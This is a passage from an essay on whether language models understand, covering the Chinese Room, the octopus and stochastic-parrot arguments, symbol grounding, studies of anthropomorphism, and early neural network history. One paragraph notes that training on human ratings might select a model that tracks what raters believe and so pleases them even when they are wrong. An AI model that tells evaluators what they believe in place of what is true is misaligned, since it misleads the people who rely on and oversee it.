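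The philosopher Jerry Fodor accepted the concession but not Searle's conclusion. He thought that symbols could have meaning if the right causal connections linked them to the world. He argued that a man shuffling paper inside a robot's head may well provide the wrong kind of connection, but that this doesn't show every kind would fail. Fodor admitted that nobody knew which connections were right.

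### Whether the room applies to a trained network

People wrote the rules in Schank's program, whereas training fits a network's weights to data. This difference doesn't affect the central premise, because Searle could work through a trained network's arithmetic in his room. He could even carry out the training by hand and still know no more Chinese than when he began.

A model with 100 billion weights performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one token, which would take him more than 6,000 years at one operation a second. Some critics think this makes our intuitions about the room unreliable. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and decides that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The theory is correct, but a hand moves the magnet far too slowly to produce visible light. The Stanford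 Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that speed may not matter to understanding itself, because meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we understand nothing. The Churchlands' comparison still gives a reason to distrust confident judgements about a process that nobody can picture.

The Churchlands and the philosopher Andy Clark thought that Searle was right about programs like Schank's but wrong about neural networks. For Clark, the important difference is that networks have a flexible, fine-grained organisation that hand-written rules lack. Searle had already considered a program that simulated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man carrying out the simulation by opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Later he imagined a gym full of people,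 each playing the part of one unit in a network. Copeland, in *The Curious Case of the Chinese Gym*, argues that this version is fallacious, because no single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese any more than a single player in the gym does.

Training does matter to Searle's claim that a program's apparent meaning exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. The claim is plausible for a restaurant script, which a programmer wrote using his own knowledge of restaurants. But nobody wrote such a script for an LLM. Its weights reflect what happens in restaurants because many people wrote about restaurants, often after eating in them. This causal history doesn't prove that anything in the network is about restaurants, but it does mean that whatever connection exists didn't come from the programmers.

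The Chinese Room therefore counts against the claim that a network understands *simply because* it runs a program with the right outputs. It can't help us decide which networks understand, since it applies equally to all programs. Searle would judge LOOK-UP and EQUATION alike, though only EQUATION captures how distance depends on time.

### A table of conversations, and Bishop's wider case

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block uses an imaginary machine to distinguish programs by how they work. He supposes that programmers have listed every sensible typed conversation of a certain length. Each time a judge types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that matches the exchange so far and prints its next line. The machine could pass as human for as long as the stored conversations lasted, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster.

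Maudlin's table of ready-made replies has the same design. Block was arguing against behaviourism, and he concluded that it matters how a system produces its behaviour, so a machine that works out its answers could still be intelligent. His example therefore applies to a trained network only to the extent that the network has memorised its replies, and by the numbers given earlier, no network could have memorised them all.

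*Artificial Intelligence Is Stupid and Causal Reasoning Will Not Fix It* (Bishop, 2021) shows that that does not answer Searle. The computer scientist Judea Pearl had credited the look-up table to Searle and dismissed it as impossibly large. Bishop objects that Searle's argument covers every possible program, including neural networks and the causal models that Pearl recommends.

Bishop also describes an image classifier that recognised a 3D-printed toy turtle almost every time. After researchers slightly altered the toy's surface, the classifier labelled it a rifle from every viewpoint they tested. People still see the altered toy as a turtle, which Bishop attributes to their understanding of what turtles are.

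The turtle is good evidence that this classifier relied on features that people ignore. It gives little support to the claim that no computation could understand, because that claim would apply even to a classifier that never made a mistake. Bishop also predicted that machines would remain unable to transfer relevant knowledge smoothly between domains. This prediction looks doubtful now that LLMs write poems and computer programs and pass law exams.

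Part of Bishop's case depends on conscious experience. Suppose someone tells a joke in Chinese and the rule book leads Searle to a suitable reply. He won't get the joke or feel like laughing, as he would if he heard it in English. Bishop concludes that the room lacks an essential, felt component of understanding. McCarthy could reply that this describes only Searle, and not any separate mind that might arise from his following the rules. But if understanding requires feeling, no amount of text or other data would be enough unless computation could produce feelings, and Bishop argues separately that it can't.

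He also takes up an argument from the physicist Roger Penrose, based on a theorem by Kurt Gödel. Suppose that *A* is a program containing every method mathematicians have for showing that a computation never stops. Number all the computations that take a single number as input, and write *C<sub>p</sub>*(*n*) for computation *p* on input *n*. *A*(*p*, *n*) stops only if *C<sub>p</sub>*(*n*) never does. Now use the same number for both inputs. *A*(*n*, *n*) depends on one number, so it must appear somewhere in the list, say at position *k*. Then:

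*A*(*k*, *k*) = *C<sub>k</sub>*(*k*)

If the left side stopped, the right side would never stop, but they are the same computation. So if *A* makes no mistakes, the computation never stops, and *A* can never report this. Mathematicians who follow the reasoning seem to know something that *A* cannot establish, which suggests that their understanding isn't a program.

The mathematicians know this only if they know that *A* makes no mistakes. They couldn't draw the conclusion if their own methods amounted to a program too complicated for anyone to verify, which they might. Bishop acknowledges that logicians have criticised the argument for decades, though they disagree about exactly where it fails. The argument also has little force against a trained network, which sometimes gets its mathematics wrong and so is not the infallible program the argument requires.

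### The octopus and the parrot

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a claim that someone who rejects all of Searle's arguments could accept. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they argue that a system trained only on the form of language has no way to learn its meaning. Form is the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents:

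meaning = a set of pairs (*e*, *i*)

Here *e* is an expression and *i* is what a speaker uses *e* to convey. Understanding an utterance means working out *i* from *e*. If someone in a stuffy room says "It's warm in here", *e* is the sentence and *i* may be a request to open the window. Neither the window nor the wish for fresh air is in the sentence.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other by telegraph through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps into the cable. It can't see the islands and knows no English at first, but it is extremely good at finding statistical patterns. It learns which words occur in similar contexts and becomes able to predict how B will reply to A.

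One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Small talk goes well, because A and B have had many similar conversations. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. O can't build it, because it doesn't know what the words for rope and coconut refer to. But it can send something like "Great idea!", which B has often said about other inventions, and A takes this as a sensible reply. Finally an angry bear chases A, who has only sticks and asks how to use them for defence. The deception fails because O has nothing useful to say.

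The bear example is a weaker test than it seems. O fails partly because A and B have never discussed bears, whereas an LLM has trained on a vast amount of text, including advice about bears and stories in which people make weapons. Current models can give A a reasonable answer. Bender and Koller could say that A is still the one who connects the words to the bear and the sticks. But then their argument rests on their definition of meaning and on the premise that form alone can't reveal the intents behind it, rather than on O's failure.

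The definition makes that premise plausible but doesn't prove it. People regularly work out things they have never observed from the traces those things leave. A historian can read a family's letters and discover a debt that nobody mentions outright. But she already knows what money and families are, so she only has to learn about this family from the letters. O has to learn everything from the messages, including that they are about anything.

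Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the view its slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper mainly about the costs and harms of large language models. "Stochastic" means involving chance. A stochastic parrot joins pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to what they mean, and readers supply the meaning. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Freire, Nahon and colleagues think people often misread the metaphor as a denial that models learn any internal structure. They take it to mean that training on text doesn't give models the grounded, social relation to meaning that human speakers have.

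Freire and colleagues add that the parrot argument works only if meaning depends on things outside the speaker's head, such as objects and communicative intents. On the conceptual role view, which ties a word's meaning to the inferences it is used in, text could supply much of that meaning. But they doubt that a model's processing is close enough to those inferences.

### The grounding problem

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition would lead to other Chinese words, and their definitions to still more. Someone who already spoke another language wouldn't have this problem, because she could link the Chinese words to words she understood. Harnad used the example to ask how a symbol could be about something in the world without relying on a person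 to interpret it.

Harnad proposed connecting a small set of basic symbols to the senses and building other meanings from them. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes could learn that a zebra is a striped horse and then recognise one at first sight. He suggested that neural networks could learn to recognise the basic categories, so he didn't take the symbol grounding problem to be an argument against networks. On his view, though, a learner with no symbols connected to the senses can only define symbols using other symbols.

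#### What text can supply

A learner with no such connections might still learn a lot about how words relate. Text can establish that north is the opposite of south and that northeast lies between north and east. But these relations would still hold if every direction word referred to the direction a quarter-turn further round, so the learner couldn't work out which way north is from text that only relates directions to each other. If someone pointed out north and east, the learner could work out the other directions.

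Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether language models have learned enough of this structure for a few examples to suffice. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), they represented directions as small text grids, in which the position of a marked cell illustrated a word such as "left", and colours as three numbers giving the amounts of red, green and blue. Without changing the models' weights, they put some labelled examples in the prompt and asked the models to name new cases, including concepts the examples had left out. For instance, a model might be given examples of "left" and then have to apply "right".

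The models ranged from a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller ones did poorly, while the largest could apply the words it had seen in the examples and several it hadn't. A model might have memorised which names go with which codes, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated all the labels together, which changes the individual pairings but keeps the relations between them. The largest model did better with rotated labels than with randomly assigned ones, as one would expect if it was using those relations.

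The result suggests that Harnad's dictionary contains more information than it seems to. GPT-3 had learned much of the structure of colour and direction from text alone, so a few examples could connect many words at once to what they stand for. But the researchers had to provide those examples, and the "world" in them consisted of numbers and typed grids. The experiment shows that a text-trained model might need only a little additional information, but it doesn't show that text alone is enough.

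#### Reference through history and selection

Other replies hold that a model's words or internal states may already be connected to the world. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that people's words often refer to things they couldn't identify. The philosopher Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he belonged to a community whose use of the word traces back to those trees. Mandelkern and Linzen think a model's words could refer in the same way, since it learned them from that community's text.

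This argument uses one of the critics' own assumptions against them. If meaning depends on connections outside the speaker's head, a speaker might have the right connections without ever having seen the object. Critics can reply that Putnam intended to use "elm" as other English speakers do, and that a model has no such intention. Even if the model's word does refer to elms, that doesn't show that the model understands what elms are. Putnam could refer to elms while knowing little more about them than that they were trees. Freire and colleagues similarly note that the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument that a model's sentences can be about the world leaves open whether the model has any mental properties.

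In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière ask how the lists of numbers inside a language model could be about anything. They draw on theories that explain what a state represents by what it was selected to do. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive. Similarly, if training keeps an internal state because it tracks some fact in the world, tracking that fact is part of the state's function, and the state can represent it correctly or incorrectly.

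Mollo and Millière argue that training on human preferences can do this, because raters prefer true answers and their judgements depend on how things are. They also think pretraining could do it in limited domains, if a state helps to predict text by tracking what the text describes. A weakness of training on ratings is that raters reward answers that look true to them, so the training might select a state for tracking what raters believe. In domains where raters are reliable, their beliefs will rarely differ from the facts, but a model that had learned only to please them would still be wrong whenever the raters were.

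### Images, actions and checked answers

Many recent systems train on more than text, which weakens some of these arguments but not others. Searle's argument still applies, because a photograph reaches a network as numbers, just as the camera's signals reached Searle as symbols inside his imagined robot. Fodor's objection to Searle also still applies. In Searle's robot, a man reads each symbol and consults a book, while in a real robot the signals act directly on the network, and Searle hasn't shown that this connection also fails to provide meaning. Bishop's requirement of felt experience applies whatever the training data, and Harnad later came to think that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

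Bender and Koller's premise, by contrast, concerns systems that learn *only* from form, so it doesn't cover a model trained on pictures with captions. Many photographs labelled "red" can connect the word to something besides other words, as Harnad wanted, and the relations already learned from text can then help the model work out which colours "orange" and "pink" refer to. But captions mostly describe what is visible, so they give little direct evidence of what a person wants when she says that a room is warm.

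A robot that learns by acting can observe the effects of its own actions, which neither text nor photographs allow. It can try to lift a box, fail, and connect "heavy" with the result. This is close to the experience that the octopus lacked when A asked about the catapult. Such experience would ground only words for things the robot can perceive or affect, but other words could build on those, as "zebra" builds on "horse" and "stripes".

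Training on checked answers gives a narrower connection. When a user asks for a program that sorts a list, the request expresses an intent, and running the program shows whether it meets at least part of that intent. A model rewarded for passing such tests is therefore learning from more than the form of the request. But learning to write sorting programs does not connect a word like "hamburger" to what it refers to.

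Mathematics may need less grounding than language about physical objects does. Nobody has seen or touched the number seven, and much of what people understand about it is how it relates to other numbers. A learner can get those relations from text and use a proof checker to correct mistakes about them. A hamburger also has relations to other things, such as restaurants and bills, but someone who knew only those wouldn't know what it looks or tastes like.

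## The view that talk of machine cognition rests on anthropomorphism

Someone who thinks text can supply meaning might still doubt that language models understand it, because people readily attribute minds to things that have none. For example, they plead with cars that won't start and accuse printers of spite. On this view, talk of machine cognition comes from the same habit, which fluent text triggers far more strongly than a printer does.

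In this debate, anthropomorphism usually means attributing human mental traits to something on evidence that doesn't support them. Psychologists define the word more neutrally. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo's *On seeing human* (2007) defines it as the tendency to attribute humanlike characteristics, motives or emotions to nonhuman agents, whether or not the attribution is correct. So a psychologist who finds that people anthropomorphise a program hasn't yet shown that they are mistaken about it.

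### Minds in triangles and in text

In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short animated film in which two triangles and a disc moved around a rectangle with a flap that opened and closed. When asked to write down what happened, only one student kept to a geometrical description. Most of the others told a story, typically about a large triangle that bullies a smaller one and chases the disc, though they presumably knew that triangles have no feelings. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) quotes Heider's later explanation of the appeal of such stories, which was that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" when seen only as movement, but motives and feelings give it a structure.

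Text can have the same effect even when a very simple program produces it. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist by searching each typed sentence for a keyword and rearranging the words around it. If someone typed "I am worried about my exams", a rule for "I am" could delete those two words, change "my" to "your" and put "How long have you been" in front of the rest, producing "How long have you been worried about your exams?" When no keyword matched, the program used a stock phrase such as "Please go on." It held no information about worry or exams. Yet Weizenbaum reported that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private.

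Freire and colleagues describe the "ELIZA effect" as the tendency to read more understanding into a program than its workings justify. ELIZA is a useful case because hardly anyone disputes that it lacked understanding. It had no internal model of what people told it and could do almost nothing with a sentence except rearrange it, so it fails on both model-based and ability-based accounts of understanding. A short, apt reply can therefore give a strong impression of understanding when there is none.

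Anthropomorphism is stronger in some people and situations than in others, and Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo trace the variation to three factors. The first is how readily knowledge about people comes to mind and how well it seems to fit, so people more often use human terms for things that look or move like a person. The second is the wish to explain and predict what is going on, and the third is the wish for company. Waytz and colleagues cite research in which making people feel lonely led them to describe their pets as more human.

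Waytz and colleagues tested whether the wish to predict things leads people to anthropomorphize them. In one experiment, people attributed more human traits to gadgets described as erratic than to gadgets described as predictable. In another, rewarding people for accurately predicting what something would do next also increased anthropomorphism. The researchers also found that thinking of a thing in human terms made it seem more predictable and easier to understand. Since a thing can seem predictable without being so, this may be why people keep anthropomorphizing even when it misleads them.

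A chatbot meets all three conditions, since it writes as people do, its users can't see how it works, and it is always available for conversation. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* offers this explanation for the results of a Polish survey, in which 74% of 1,736 respondents attributed at least minimal consciousness to ChatGPT. However, the paper reports only small associations with age, education and politics, which don't show that loneliness or puzzlement produced the answers.

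### What people attribute to ChatGPT

The best-known figures come from a 2024 study by the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming. They gave 300 people in the US a short description of ChatGPT and asked them to rate, from 1 to 100, whether it had conscious experiences. About 67% gave it some chance, meaning any rating above 1. Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* claimed from this that most people think LLMs have experiences "just like humans", although the 67% includes people who chose a rating as low as 2.

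For *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 Americans the same question in the summer of 2024. This time 43% chose the lowest rating, and the median was 6. Participants also rated 20 specific capacities. Ratings for capacities related to intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, averaged 59 out of 100, while ratings for those related to experience, such as fear and pleasure, averaged 12.

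People credit ChatGPT with much more cognition than feeling, so they don't simply mistake it for a person. Most experts would call even the low ratings for experience too high, but critics and supporters disagree about whether a rating of 59 is too high for intelligence. The survey can't settle that because it measured only what people believe.

The same participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change each answer after seeing advice they thought came from ChatGPT. The researchers had taken the advice from people who answered the questions earlier. It was right about 62% of the time, roughly as often as the participants' own first answers. When the advice disagreed with them, participants switched 58% of the time. Those who rated ChatGPT's intelligence higher were more likely to switch, but those who thought it more conscious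 were not.

Participants had reason to expect ChatGPT to know population figures, and they couldn't check the advice as they went along. Still, a belief about the system's intelligence influenced their decisions even though ChatGPT had played no part in the advice. Such a belief can therefore persist without support from the system's actual abilities.

People also seem to be impressed by the wrong features of a reply. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotional expression made a chatbot seem conscious more than apparent knowledge did. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of such self-reflection. A model can learn this phrase from the many people who have written it, and developers can reward or discourage it during training. The phrase is therefore weak evidence that a model keeps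 track of its own uncertainty. Testing for that would require checking whether the model uses the phrase more often when it is wrong.

Familiarity doesn't appear to weaken the impression. Colombatto said in Imprint's *Tool or conscious entity?* that she and Fleming had expected frequent users to see ChatGPT as a tool, but those users attributed more consciousness to it. People who see a mind in ChatGPT may also choose to use it more. Technical knowledge doesn't always prevent the impression either. In 2022 a Google engineer claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient because it could discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. Google rejected the claim.

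### The field's vocabulary

Researchers may encourage anthropomorphism through their choice of words. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is a name that reminds programmers what a piece of code is for. A researcher trying to write a program that understands stories may call its main routine UNDERSTAND and then feel that the work is half done, although the computer would carry out the same steps under any other name. McDermott suggested calling the routine G0034 and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it understood something.

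The field's name was similarly wishful. John McCarthy recalled in a 1973 debate that he invented the term "artificial intelligence" while trying to raise money for a summer study in 1956. He and Claude Shannon had earlier given a collection of papers the more modest title "Automata Studies", and he was disappointed that the papers they received were about automata. He wanted a name for the long-term goal of human-level intelligence. The term described that goal accurately, but people now use it for whatever the field has produced so far.

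The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the neuroscientist Anna Christina Nobre argue that talk of machine cognition is part of a larger exchange of terms between AI and the sciences of brain and mind. AI developed faster than its vocabulary, so its researchers borrowed words such as "learning", "memory", "neuron" and "attention" from those sciences. In psychology, attention means giving priority to the signals that matter for what a person or animal is doing, while a transformer's attention is a step that adjusts lists of numbers. Floridi and Nobre consider the resemblance superficial, but people still associate the borrowed words with their original meanings, and anyone who hears that a model "learns" will naturally wonder whether it learns as a child does.

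Brain scientists have in turn borrowed terms from computing, describing the brain as encoding, storing and retrieving information. This shared vocabulary makes brains and computers sound alike before anyone compares them. Floridi and Nobre doubt that anyone can reform the language, but they hope its associations will fade, as they did with "horsepower". James Watt used that unit to compare his steam engines with draft horses, and people now use it without supposing that engines resemble horses.

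McDermott's advice also applies to unflattering names. Renaming a routine from G0034 to AUTOCOMPLETE doesn't change what it does, so that label is no better as evidence than UNDERSTAND. Floridi and Nobre write as if it were settled that AI systems are not intelligent, but the history of a word can't establish that. If someone showed that a model does what learning or reasoning requires, the borrowed word would fit.

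The philosopher Adriana Placani goes further in *Anthropomorphism in AI* (2024), calling anthropomorphism both a form of hype and a fallacy. The hype exaggerates what systems can do, and the fallacy distorts moral judgements, including those about whether to trust a system and who is responsible for harm. For example, a patient may trust a chatbot's medical advice because she believes it cares about her. But her reasoning is mistaken only if the chatbot doesn't care. It is easy to accept that a chatbot doesn't care, but harder to assume that it doesn't, say, work out a diagnosis, so calling anthropomorphism a fallacy doesn't settle a dispute about cognition.

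#### Whether the wording changes opinions

Critics of this vocabulary generally assume that it affects what people believe. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this assumption on 815 people in the US. Each person read one of five packets of articles. Two packets were about LLMs and two about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. For each technology, one packet used anthropomorphic language and the other gave the same information without it. For example, one version mentioned that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. The researchers included the fifth packet, which warned of catastrophic risks from AI, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views at all.

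Before and after reading, participants answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared the changes using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor measures how many times more probable the results are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, it can provide evidence that something had no effect.

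The warnings made readers see AI's effect on society less favourably and reduced their confidence in safety testing, but the anthropomorphic wording made little or no difference. For both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of the wording on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For the LLM articles alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on whether people expected AI to match human teachers. Participants also described a chatbot conversation in writing before and after reading. The anthropomorphic LLM articles didn't make these descriptions more anthropomorphic than the plain articles did.

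Hou and colleagues didn't ask participants whether AI systems think or understand, so the wording might still affect those beliefs. A single session also can't measure the effect of hearing for years that machines learn and think, which most participants had probably heard many times by 2026. But anyone who blames the vocabulary for public misconceptions now needs evidence for that claim. People may get the impression of a mind mainly from talking to the systems, in which case better terminology would do little to remove it.

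### From a bias to a debunking argument

A debunking argument challenges a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. If a red lamp makes every wall look red, then seeing a red wall under the lamp is no reason to think that the wall is red. The corresponding argument about language models runs as follows:

1. People credit language models with understanding largely because the models produce fluent, responsive text.
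2. Fluent, responsive text prompts this reaction whether or not understanding produced it.
3. Therefore, the reaction is weak evidence that the models understand.

Freire and colleagues call the reaction "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds. The film and ELIZA support the second premise, at least for brief encounters.

An example with invented numbers shows how weak the evidence could be. Suppose Maria thinks there is a 0.20 probability that a certain system has cognition, and then learns that it writes fluently. She thinks the probability of such fluency is 0.95 if the system has cognition. She puts it at 0.90 if the system doesn't, because training on human text would probably produce fluent writing anyway. Bayes' theorem gives:

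probability of cognition, given fluency = (0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.19 / 0.91 ≈ 0.21

Maria has learned almost nothing about whether the system has cognition. Asking a thousand other users for their impressions wouldn't help much, since they would all be reacting to the same fluency. The large majorities in surveys are therefore not evidence for machine cognition.

They don't help the critics either. Maria's probability rose from 0.20 to 0.21, and someone who began at 0.60 would end at about 0.61. The argument removes a reason to believe in machine cognition but gives no reason to believe it is absent. Someone persuaded by functionalism and someone persuaded by the Chinese Room will disagree almost as much at the end as they did at the start.

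Maria's result depends almost entirely on her figure of 0.90 for the probability of fluency without cognition. Freire and colleagues recount that Descartes thought no machine could arrange words to suit the endless variety of situations that people can respond to, so he would have put this probability near zero. If Maria had used 0.01, her result would have been about 0.96, and fluency would have been excellent evidence of cognition.

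ELIZA could seem humanlike only briefly, so it doesn't justify a figure as high as 0.90 for the conversations people now have with LLMs. Critics also can't cite LLMs as examples of fluency without cognition, since whether LLMs have cognition is what is in dispute. Their best support is Maudlin's point about how developers make the models. Because of how they are made, humanlike text from them is less surprising than it would be from a machine built for another purpose.

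Cappelen and Dever reply that the impression of talking to someone quickly disappears with ELIZA but lasts with an LLM. Freire and colleagues answer that models can become less accurate in long conversations, and that a more durable impression may only be a stronger ELIZA effect. They are right about the impression, but a long conversation can also leave the user with a working program, which the ELIZA effect doesn't explain. Tests that don't rely on fluency are therefore very important.

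#### Prediction as a reason to attribute a mind

Mental descriptions also help people predict what a model will do. A user can often foresee ChatGPT's reply by treating it as a helpful, honest assistant with beliefs and goals. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out an argument that the best explanation for this might be that ChatGPT has psychological mechanisms relevantly like ours. Fodor defended the reality of human beliefs similarly, arguing that everyday psychology predicts people too well to be false.

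The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of predicting behaviour the intentional stance. A chess player may expect a program to move its queen because it "wants" to protect the piece, which is much easier than working through its code. Freire and colleagues stress that a person can take this stance without deciding what is really inside the program.

Heider and Simmel's film shows how a mental description could work even if the thing it describes has no mind. Viewers made sense of the triangles by giving them motives because the two psychologists had arranged the movements to suggest motives. A language model's output also depends on people with beliefs and goals, who wrote its training text, so we would expect talk of beliefs and goals to fit that output fairly well even if the model had none. But the film was finished before anyone saw it, and the triangles couldn't respond to a viewer,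 while a model responds to requests that nobody had made when it was trained. If descriptions in terms of beliefs keep predicting those responses, something inside the model must produce the pattern, though it might not be much like a human belief.

### Bias against machine minds

People can also fail to recognise a mind that is there. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this error "anthropodenial" in *Anthropomorphism and Anthropodenial* (1999), meaning a refusal to see humanlike traits in other animals or animal-like traits in ourselves. A scientist anxious to avoid anthropomorphism might describe a tickled chimpanzee as producing "vocalised panting" when the obvious word is laughter. De Waal thought that avoiding the humanlike description needed as much defence as using it. Humans and chimpanzees are close relatives, and when close relatives behave alike, the causes are probably alike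 too.

That reasoning doesn't extend to language models, which have no common ancestor with us. Their output resembles ours because they were trained on ours, which leaves open whether similar processes produce it. But de Waal's warning about cold descriptions does apply to them. Someone who insists that a model only "generates tokens consistent with" an answer still has to say why that description is better than the alternative. Language may even lead the same person to overestimate a chatbot that says "I might be wrong" and underestimate a crow, which can't say so.

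Cameron Buckner's *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (2023) discusses another version of the error, "anthropofabulation", which means judging other minds against an inflated picture of human thought. For instance, critics complain that a network can't report the real reasons for its decisions, but psychologists have found that people often make up plausible reasons after the fact and sincerely believe them. Accurate self-report is therefore too strict a requirement for cognition, because it would exclude much human cognition. A network would still have to meet whatever requirement replaces it.

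In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf look for such bias in how researchers test models. They warn that a model may have an ability but fail a test of it for an unrelated reason. In one of their cases, models seemed to handle sentences with nested clauses worse than people did, but the people had practised on examples before the test and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at DeepMind, put a few examples in the prompt, a large model did better than the people had.

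Failure under unfair conditions, like fluency, is weak evidence because it is about as likely whether or not a system has cognition. Suppose a test is so awkward for language models that Maria's system would fail it with probability 0.90 if it had cognition and 0.95 if it didn't. If she again starts with a probability of 0.20 that the system has cognition, a failure lowers it only to 0.18 / 0.94, or about 0.19.

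Millière and Rathkopf also object to dismissing a model's method just because people use a different one. An example is a network that adds with a last-digit rule and an estimate instead of carrying. The difference can matter, because an unfamiliar method may fail on sums where carrying would work, but a researcher can check this by testing the network on harder sums. If it is as reliable with ten-digit numbers as with two-digit ones, the complaint that it isn't "really" adding amounts to saying that a person would add differently.

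## What the name "neural network" suggests and what it leaves out

The name "neural network" likens a network to a brain, even if the network adds numbers without carrying. Scientists devised the first neural networks to explain how nervous systems work, and engineers kept the word "neural" when they used the same mathematics for other purposes.

### From nerve cells to the perceptron

*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) treats the firing of a nerve cell as a statement that is either true or false. In this model, a cell fires when enough of its inputs fire together. A cell with inputs A and B computes "A and B" if it needs both inputs to fire, and "A or B" if it needs only one. An inhibitory input stops the cell from firing, so a cell can also compute "A and not B".

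McCulloch and Pitts used these pieces to model an illusion. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for only a moment, but cold if it stays longer. Time in their net passes in equal steps. The cell for cold fires if the cold receptor fired at both of the last two steps. The cell for heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step ago, or if the cold receptor fired three steps ago but not two steps ago. A cold touch lasting one step therefore triggers only the cell for heat. They pointed out that differently wired nets could produce the same illusion.

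They also assumed that the wiring never changes, although they knew that learning changes it. They argued that an imaginary net with fixed connections could replace any net that learns and behave the same way, but added that neither of them considered this equivalence "a factual explanation" of learning. They used their model to prove what simplified cells could compute, and they acknowledged the simplifications.

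The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt wanted a model that did learn. Rosenblatt (1958), in *The Perceptron*, described a "hypothetical nervous system, or machine" that learns from experience by changing the strength of its connections, rather than by storing pictures of what it has seen. A similar pattern later tends to produce the same response.

An early test of a neural network, simulated on an IBM 704 computer, used cards marked on the left or the right. According to *The machine that learned too early* (2026), the program could tell them apart after 50 trials. When it gave a wrong answer, it adjusted its weights slightly towards the right one. Guinness World Records' *First artificial neural network* describes a scanner that turned each card into a grid of 400 black or white cells. Training produced high weights for cells on one side and low weights for those on the other. The researchers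 supplied the correct answer for each training card, so the program "taught itself" only in the sense that nobody wrote the rule.

It also learned something narrower than "left" and "right" suggest. If someone scrambled the 400 cells in the same way on every card, a person would no longer see a left or a right side. But a learner that only adds up the weights of the black cells would do just as well, because the sum doesn't depend on which cells are neighbours.

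In July 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the Navy, which funded the work, expected a computer that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes a headline the newspaper ran that month, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". According to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, Rosenblatt himself made a similar prediction about conscious brains that could reproduce themselves on an assembly line.

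Rosenblatt encouraged the reporters whose coverage he later criticized. In his laboratory's magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) announced the coming birth of a machine that could identify its surroundings "without any human training or control", under a heading that said it "responds like the human mind". In *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt (1962) compared the press to "a pack of happy bloodhounds" and complained of a headline about a Frankenstein monster.

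The same article gives more modest figures for a perceptron with 100 units for each answer, trained on 100 squares and 100 circles. Rosenblatt's theory predicted that it would correctly classify a figure it had seen before with probability 0.92 and a new one with probability 0.85. Without an experimenter to impose the right answers, this perceptron would end up giving the same response to everything. Rosenblatt had a proof that a modified version would form its own categories, but he had not yet built that version.

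By 1962 Frank Rosenblatt was calling the perceptron "first and foremost a brain model" and leaving its engineering uses to others. Most developers of neural networks now want a system that works and care little whether it works the way a brain does.

### A unit and a nerve cell

The computer scientist Kilian Weinberger told Smithsonian magazine that even one artificial neuron was impressive for the hardware of the time. An artificial neuron and a nerve cell both combine many inputs, giving some more weight than others, and neither simply passes on the total. They are very different in most other respects.

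A nerve cell sends brief electrical pulses called spikes, and their timing can matter as well as their number. A unit in a typical network outputs a single number, which one can interpret as a cell's average firing rate. An average rate omits the timing, so it would not be enough to run McCulloch and Pitts's temperature net, which depends on the step at which each cell fires.

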